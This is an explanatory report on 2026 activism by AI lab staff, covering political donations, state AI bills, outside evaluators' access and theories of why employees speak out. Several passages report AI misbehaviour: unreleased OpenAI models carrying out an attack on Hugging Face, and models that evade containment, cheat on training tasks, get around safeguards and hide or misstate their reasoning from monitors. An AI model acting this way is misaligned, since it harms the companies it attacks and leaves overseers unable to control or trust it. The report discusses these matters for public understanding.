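Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It supports candidates for Congress who are friendly to the AI industry. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

By February, when Brockman was one of President Trump's largest donors, staff were uneasy about his political giving. Some thought he was giving more than OpenAI's business interests required, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays a WIRED report. Others saw the gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

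According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on 1 June. This was presumably the post in which OpenAI declared that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after that post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the message only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

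Brockman cited the effect on colleagues as a problem in a message to them that he had not written for the public. He wrote it before the Hugging Face hack in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, which rules out both as causes. But anyone writing to unhappy colleagues is likely to mention their unhappiness, and he was also under pressure from elsewhere. The online campaign QuitGPT had urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his support for Trump. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, credited progressives with making the super PAC toxic, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The second payment was due in the first quarter and never arrived, so he may have had doubts for months.

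Some OpenAI staff went further in July and pledged over $200,000 in total to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The pledges came too late to have caused his decision, but they suggest how strongly some staff felt. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the decision.

Staff influence is easier to see here than in the other two cases, but the decision was about Brockman's own money, and OpenAI had always called the donation personal. The decision also did little to stop Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In late October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

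### OpenAI's support for state bills

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while at least 15 of its employees publicly supported it. As late as April 2026, the company backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from civil liability for some catastrophes. The bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land.

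OpenAI also endorsed a very different Illinois bill, SB 315. The state's House of Representatives passed it on 27 May (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Leading labs must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay for annual independent audits, a first in American law. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, so a company with weak standards could still pass. OpenAI could support both bills without much contradiction, because a company can accept audits and still want protection from lawsuits.

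In August, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to have to notify an organisation promptly if one of their models broke into its systems. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills:

- **SB 813** would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
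- **AB 1405** would set rules for AI auditors, including on their independence.
- **SB 1119** would protect children who use companion chatbots.
- **AB 1864** would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". His post appeared the day after Coxon resigned, but it covered four bills and a plan for federal law, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun preparing it earlier. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could no longer do much to shape them, though its support might still have mattered to Governor Newsom.

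Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson replied that there was a lot of internal debate, but that what the company sees in its own technology "ultimately drives" its positions. These explanations overlap, because executives learn what the technology can do largely from their researchers. Lehane cited an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as one reason for acting.

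Staff opinion alone can't explain the change. OpenAI opposed state regulation in 2024 even though some employees wanted it. By 2026 many more employees were speaking publicly, but other things had changed too. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the company's call for binding federal rules to its agents' attack on another company. People close to the companies told Axios that executives now saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

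Companies also had a business reason to support state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard. A company that already must meet that standard has good reason to want other states to copy it instead of writing their own. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing harm might be only part of OpenAI's motive for wanting a tougher SB 53. Strict rules can also hold back competitors, although Lehane wanted frontier safety requirements to apply only to a handful of well-funded labs, not to start-ups.

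Employees probably made OpenAI change its position faster or more completely than it otherwise would have. The direct evidence is the employees' own accounts, and nobody has published an internal message about the bills like the one Brockman wrote about his donation.

### The promises to outside evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised in his essay on pacing to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI had already let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The promised access would let evaluators watch how a company works as well as test its models.

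Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. By then some employees were urging their executives to pause, and Joe Benton had called for independent assessors the day before the essay appeared. Their pressure may have affected when Amodei published and how far he went, but he cited the speed of recent progress and the damage that future AI agents could do. Altman's promise responded to Anthropic's, so competition between the two companies may explain it just as well as anything OpenAI's staff did.

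Both companies also had to consider investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Outside evaluators help reassure governments without necessarily slowing growth, and using them let training continue, although some employees had asked for a pause.

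By the end of September the companies had made a similar promise to the government. Six technology executives, including Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that committed their companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What the evaluators had received by December

The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Within a week of the promises, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the new arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

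On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Its details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

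| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | A set investigation into whether models could secretly work against the company |
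| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction still matters after the October dismissals, because an employee who tells Apollo about a problem has to trust that Apollo can find other evidence for it or that OpenAI will admit it.

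METR's first assessment at OpenAI is also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

By December, Anthropic had kept most of its promise to METR, and OpenAI had begun to keep its own. Anthropic's other evaluators had much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing its work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needed approval to publish. Each company also chose its own evaluators, which worried some experts.

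Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had picked credible organisations without being forced to, but thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it could still give the evaluators more access.

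### The complaint in Washington

Staff influence has irritated some people in government. Policymakers told Axios that AI companies were inconsistent, opposing proposals at one point and supporting them at another. A person close to the Trump administration said OpenAI was no longer leading on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" the company. Curi thought any deal the companies made with the government or with each other would now also need the support of their top scientists.

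A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the accord. The critic also blames researchers for an inconsistency that executives helped create. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI while a group he had helped fund was trying to elect opponents of AI regulation. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of "lip service to regulation", though his group exists to fight Leading the Future.

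The complaint depends partly on what the administration wanted from OpenAI. After meeting AI executives that week, Trump said the industry should police itself. Officials who agree with him will see a company as unreliable if its staff push it towards regulation. State legislators who wanted OpenAI to stop opposing their bills are more likely to have welcomed the change.

### The anonymous accounts of November 2026

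*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. They also said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

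On the technical side, they worried that models were getting better at cheating on their training tasks, including by getting around safeguards. They also worried that models were revealing less of their reasoning, or giving misleading accounts of it, which made them harder to monitor. One researcher said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Business Today reports that outsiders would then get limited access through products for business, science or mathematics, and notes that internal use has its own risks. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their executives no longer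 understood how serious the danger was.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it, and that Anthropic might accept delays even if they hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's report, neither company denied that the debate was taking place or promised to stop training.

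More than two dozen sources are enough to show that people were having this argument, but not how common each view was. The sources included people outside the companies, and Mills did not say how many worked at each one, what their jobs were, or how many wanted training to stop. "Many employees" could mean several hundred people or a few dozen on the teams closest to the models. The most alarmed people were probably the most likely to talk, as with the New York Times report in September.

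Outsiders also can't judge how dangerous the models are from the number of sources. Several people may have heard about the same test from the same colleague, and readers can't ask what happened or whether someone has since fixed the problem. Anonymity was a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't judge the sources' expertise or motives.

The public record supports some of what they said. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI had publicly slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Anthropic had disclosed the same month that it was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" internally, where it did better than the company's other models at many tasks. But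 according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called this one of many exploratory models that it never meant to release. A lab can therefore withhold a stronger model without having decided that it is too dangerous to release.

Democrats in Congress responded quickly. Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called waiting until the next year to act "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony would let lawmakers ask what each witness had seen and how many colleagues agreed. By early December, no current employee appears to have backed the November claims by name.

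## Why employees speak out and how concern spreads between companies

In September 2026, some AI company employees said publicly, under their own names, that AI could kill everyone. Two months later, some of their colleagues described unreleased models to a reporter anonymously. Most of the people who speak up seem to believe what they say, but many had believed it for years without saying so publicly. When they speak also depends on what they expect their colleagues to do.

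### How sincere the belief is

The best-known survey of lab staff is an internal poll that Anthropic ran between 9 and 12 August 2026, which drew 1,334 responses from roughly a quarter of the workforce. Later that month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of Anthropic respondents expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

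None of the poll's reported results are about catastrophe. They are good evidence that Anthropic staff expect very fast progress, which is the premise of the worry, but someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and welcome it. People who expect little from AI also rarely apply to Anthropic. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that the company has a conflict of interest, because its value depends on what people think AI will be able to do.

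Surveys that ask about catastrophe have mostly reached people other than AI company employees. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The survey received 1,489 responses, from only about a tenth of the people approached, and worried researchers may have been more willing to take part.

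In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published From Inside, a series of video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of what frontier lab staff think about extinction, so claims about what "most" of them believe are guesses.

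Financial sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than survey answers. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity, and Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares. Research on whistleblowers in other industries also suggests that motives like theirs are common. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 1978 to 2020 and found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of them. Money played a part in 27%. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as altruistic, so the researchers compared several accounts of each case. But they drew their sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers who had succeeded in reporting something. People who blow the whistle for selfish reasons rarely become well known, so the sample may overstate how common moral motives are.

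### What insiders know

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identified three kinds of claim that technology workers make to justify having a say in what their company builds. Workers may say that the technology affects them, that they should have some control over the product of their labour, or that they know the system better than anyone else. A catastrophe would affect everybody, so AI staff who warn about one rely mostly on the other two claims.

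Some of the July signatories described this knowledge in their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code with Claude's help, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. An anonymous colleague wrote that many politicians still suspected claims about AI's capabilities were marketing, and did not realise that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four".

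In Anthropic's poll, staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI can do now, which is limited evidence against the idea that staff worry more mainly because they have seen abilities that the public has not. About a quarter of each group thought that a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of Americans. Staff therefore seem to differ from the public mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve, perhaps because they have watched it change their own jobs.

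Secret knowledge probably matters more for specific warnings. Some of the people who spoke to Axios in November had direct knowledge of the unreleased models they were worried about. But someone who had read the public reports on the Hugging Face attack could have said most of what Coxon and his colleagues said in September.

### Responsibility and the fear of losing leverage

Some employees say they feel responsible for telling the public. Irving told Reuters, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). But feeling responsible can also keep people in their jobs. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Samuel Marks gave a similar reason for doing safety research at Anthropic (*Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill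 Us All'*, TheWrap, 2026).

This motive is hard to test because most of the evidence is self-reported. If guilt about building the technology were the main reason, the people who train models would probably be the most outspoken. A few have been, including Coxon and David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI and wrote in July that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown. But many of the best-known warnings have come from safety researchers, who have less to feel guilty about and spend their working days thinking about the danger.

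Employees may also want to act before AI can replace them. The median respondent to Anthropic's poll thought that by the end of 2030 AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anyone who believes that has good reason to use their leverage soon, and DeepMind's union organisers have said this is why they are in a hurry.

Other staff show less sign of this fear. In the same poll, 95% expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year, NDTV reports. When Cloud and Nicholas Joseph signed the July statement, both wrote about the automation of their own work, but they treated it as a danger to society and did not mention their bargaining position. The fear of losing leverage therefore explains the push for a union better than it explains the open letters.

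### Why people who agree stay silent

Employees have reason to be cautious about speaking out. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57% suffered damage to their careers. These figures are ranges because the record was unclear in some cases. Before reporting, many had feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

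AIWI traced what happened to six named people who had raised concerns. Three had founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still worked for the company they had raised concerns about. Another "won legal vindication but cannot find work", AIWI reports. Six cases are too few to show how likely each outcome is, but people deciding whether to speak out will have heard of some of them.

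AI employees often expect the consequences of raising concerns to be milder than dismissal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, thought that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences". These are harder to prove than a dismissal, and the law offers less protection against them. Employees in the From Inside videos said that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, so a researcher who urges caution could lose standing without anyone breaking a rule.

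Uncertainty keeps people quiet too. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most people AIWI surveyed at frontier labs did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted their ability to judge whether a concern was serious. People who doubt their own judgement usually look at what their colleagues are doing, and may conclude that there is nothing to worry about if those colleagues are quiet as well.

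Many employees who speak out now talk to journalists anonymously. AIWI counted 16 cases of insiders raising AI safety concerns this way between March 2025 and February 2026. These disclosures inform the public but do little to reassure nervous colleagues, who cannot tell whether the source still works at the company.

### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how a group can stay silent about something most of its members believe. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Each person who hides a view makes it seem less common, which gives others who hold it another reason to hide it too. Public opinion can then look stable for years and change suddenly. Kuran used the theory to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone,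 including many of the people who took part.

Kuran's theory only partly fits the AI labs. Coxon's account of senior people who voiced their fear only in private is close to what Kuran described. But the messages in the Anthropic group chat suggest that at least some staff were open with each other about their views. They still could not know whether their colleagues would support someone who expressed those views in public.

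People can also express support they don't feel, as some OpenAI employees may have done when they signed the November 2023 letter under pressure from colleagues. Since others may agree but stay silent, the number of signatures can be higher or lower than the number of people who agree.

### Thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how action spreads through a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

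Suppose ten colleagues at a lab all think their company is being reckless, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of the others have. For the first person that number is 0, for the second it is 1, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second to speak. Two people have then spoken, which is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

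If the colleague with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and now has a threshold of 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers falls from ten to one. Although the two groups hold identical opinions, an observer would probably conclude that the first was full of worried people and the second had a lone eccentric.

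| Situation | Thresholds | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One colleague is more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| An alarming event then lowers every threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The last row shows how a trigger event like the Hugging Face attack can get a stalled group speaking out again. The event only has to make speaking seem a little more urgent or a little less odd, and it doesn't need to change anyone's mind about AI.

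A respected colleague can have the same effect. If the others in the stalled group count the first speaker as two people, both people with a threshold of 2 will join, and everyone else will follow. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon probably had this sort of influence in September.

Anonymity makes signing safer but may make each signature less persuasive. Suppose one of the two colleagues with a threshold of 2 would sign anonymously after one other person had signed. If the rest count this as a full signature, the total reaches two and all ten eventually sign. If they count it as half, because they can't check who it is, the total is one and a half and no one else signs. The July statement's organisers reduced this problem by listing the anonymous signatories, with their employers, among hundreds of names that colleagues would recognise.

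### Common knowledge

John Schulman wrote that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of signatories can achieve this because everyone can see it and can see that others have seen it. A confidential staff survey cannot, even if the company emails the result to each employee separately, because employees would not know whether their colleagues had seen it.

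Common knowledge can get more people in a stalled group to speak without changing anyone's threshold. In the group where only one person speaks, nobody has a threshold above 9, so all ten could speak at once if each were sure that the other nine would. The same people with the same opinions can therefore end up with either one speaker or ten, depending on what they expect of each other. A list that appears with many names already on it helps because nobody has to be the second person to speak.

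The July statement showed employees that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors would sign a cautiously worded request, but not how many of them thought AI might kill everyone. Some signatories believed it had established more than it did.

Still, signing the statement, which was mild and had a thousand other signatories, may have made it easier to write a blunt post alone in September. Coxon had signed it, and so had at least seven of the people who publicly joined him within a week, including Hubinger, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind. But perhaps the most worried people did both, and would have spoken out in September without the statement.

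### What the threshold model leaves out

Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so after people speak out, one can always say they did so because others had reached their thresholds. This makes the model much more useful for showing how sudden change can happen than for predicting when it will.

The model also assumes that everyone in the group can see everyone else, but employees mostly see their own team and the people they follow online. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024. A worried researcher in a siloed company might never learn that people on other teams share the concern.

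In Granovetter's basic model, nobody tries to stop the process, and people who have spoken do not fall silent again. AI companies can raise or lower their employees' thresholds for speaking out. OpenAI may have raised them in October by dismissing three safety researchers. Dario Amodei presumably lowered them at Anthropic by signing the July statement, at least for people who wanted to say something equally mild.

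The model describes whether people speak out, and it applies equally well if their concerns are mistaken. Outsiders can therefore learn something about the mood at the labs from the many people who spoke within a few days, but little about how dangerous AI is.

### How concern passes from one company to another

In his 2020 study of activism by the AI community, Haydn Belfield argued that its successes depended on a coherent shared culture as well as on workers' bargaining power. He treated AI researchers partly as an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and values about how to deal with it. This helps explain why an argument at one lab so often appears at another, since many researchers belonged to the community before they joined any particular company.

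People who change employer take their worries with them. Coxon, Jan Leike, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler all worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Nanda went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. But a worried researcher at OpenAI is also more likely than a contented one to apply to Anthropic. The much higher share of Anthropic staff who signed the July statement could therefore come mostly from who applies to work there, with little persuasion involved.

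**Joint papers** require researchers at competing companies to agree on exact wording, as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and their co-authors did in their 2025 paper on monitorability. In late September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others used another paper to urge policymakers to look into how the industry was building self-improving models, according to The Jerusalem Post. These papers are solid evidence that researchers at different companies share ideas, though people usually write a paper together because they already hold similar views.

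**Social circles** are harder to document. Qureshi describes how the journalist Jasmine Sun has studied Silicon Valley's AI subcultures by going to their parties and conferences and interviewing people off the record. In the clearest example of in-person discussion across labs, employees gathered after the Hugging Face attack and talked about what to do.

**Non-profits and evaluators** give people at different companies someone to talk to who is not a competitor. Two non-profits helped with the July statement, Palisade featured staff from three labs in one video series, and former Anthropic and Google DeepMind researchers became colleagues at METR. Ideas can also spread this way. For example, Balesni posted Ryan Greenblatt's proposal on less readable models inside OpenAI.

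Beri and Baker found that half of the whistleblowers they studied first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it. This pattern may make outside groups more important over time. Korbak and Balesni followed a similar path at OpenAI, from internal warnings to an open letter. A company that wants fewer public letters therefore has a practical reason to act on the internal warnings that usually come first.

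**Posts on X** spread concern fastest and provide the best evidence on timing. Coxon's post saying that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reproduced it on 10 September. Hubinger's reply passed ten million, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen*. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out within days, and several mentioned or echoed Coxon, so his post must have influenced when they spoke. It probably influenced their beliefs much less.

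For all these routes, it is hard to tell whether concern spread from person to person or people reacted separately to the same news. Staff at every lab read about the Hugging Face attack, and many were watching AI take over parts of their jobs. They might have become worried at about the same time even if they had never met. The routes between companies better explain why they used the same words and proposals, and why so many spoke in the same week, than why they were worried.

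### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics' main charges are that these warnings advertise the companies' products, invite regulation the companies would like, and draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

One criticism of the warnings is that they work as advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds worth buying or investing in. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has advised the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the September posts shocked her but that some of it might be PR, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching stock market listings. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in her From Inside interview that viewers should be wary of what she said because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

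The content of the warnings makes them poor advertising. Dagens PS found it hard to read Hubinger's admission about the missing alignment plan as a show of strength. Even before Coxon resigned, the labs were worried that the public disliked AI and hated data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so frightening people further would have been an odd way to promote AI. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang called the fears a distraction, even though his company, Nvidia, sells chips to the labs and would gain from any hype.

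Hall's suspicion is still reasonable when applied to the companies. Investors may hear "dangerously powerful" differently from voters, and a company can benefit from its employees' warnings even if the employees are sincere.

Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020, called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture" in an interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She argued that the companies should be liable under existing laws. Some company proposals support her charge. Tom's Hardware notes that a safety bill Anthropic proposed would apply only if AI caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would leave out nearly all the harm people currently complain about.

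Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, answered both charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people talk about ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing to accept that the signatories mean what they say. That may be true of some critics, but it does not answer Gebru, whose argument is about what the companies would gain. A better reply is that staff have sometimes asked for rules their employers opposed, as they did over SB 1047 in 2024.

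Critics can call the warnings a distraction without questioning anyone's motives. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson argues that it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and people's ability to think for themselves than about an extinction whose probability and path are deeply uncertain. Most Americans seem to have similar priorities. In a poll of 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that AI would cost jobs, while 27% feared that it would escape human control, the least common fear, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

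One answer is that present and catastrophic harms now overlap. The Hugging Face attack was a cybercrime against a real company, and it was also the best public evidence that a lab could lose control of its models. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators access would help with both. But a worldwide pause or a treaty on self-improving AI would take politicians' time away from jobs and privacy, so critics who think extinction very unlikely have good reason to object.

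Some of the industry's long-standing opponents distrust the companies but still take the danger seriously. The digital rights group Fight for the Future titled its September statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (Common Dreams, *Statement*, 2026). Gary Marcus, who has criticised the technology behind chatbots for years, thinks these models lack common sense and that "powerful" is a vague word for them. He nevertheless concluded in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) that many people in the industry were genuinely scared, and had reason to be, because companies had given internet access to models they could not control.
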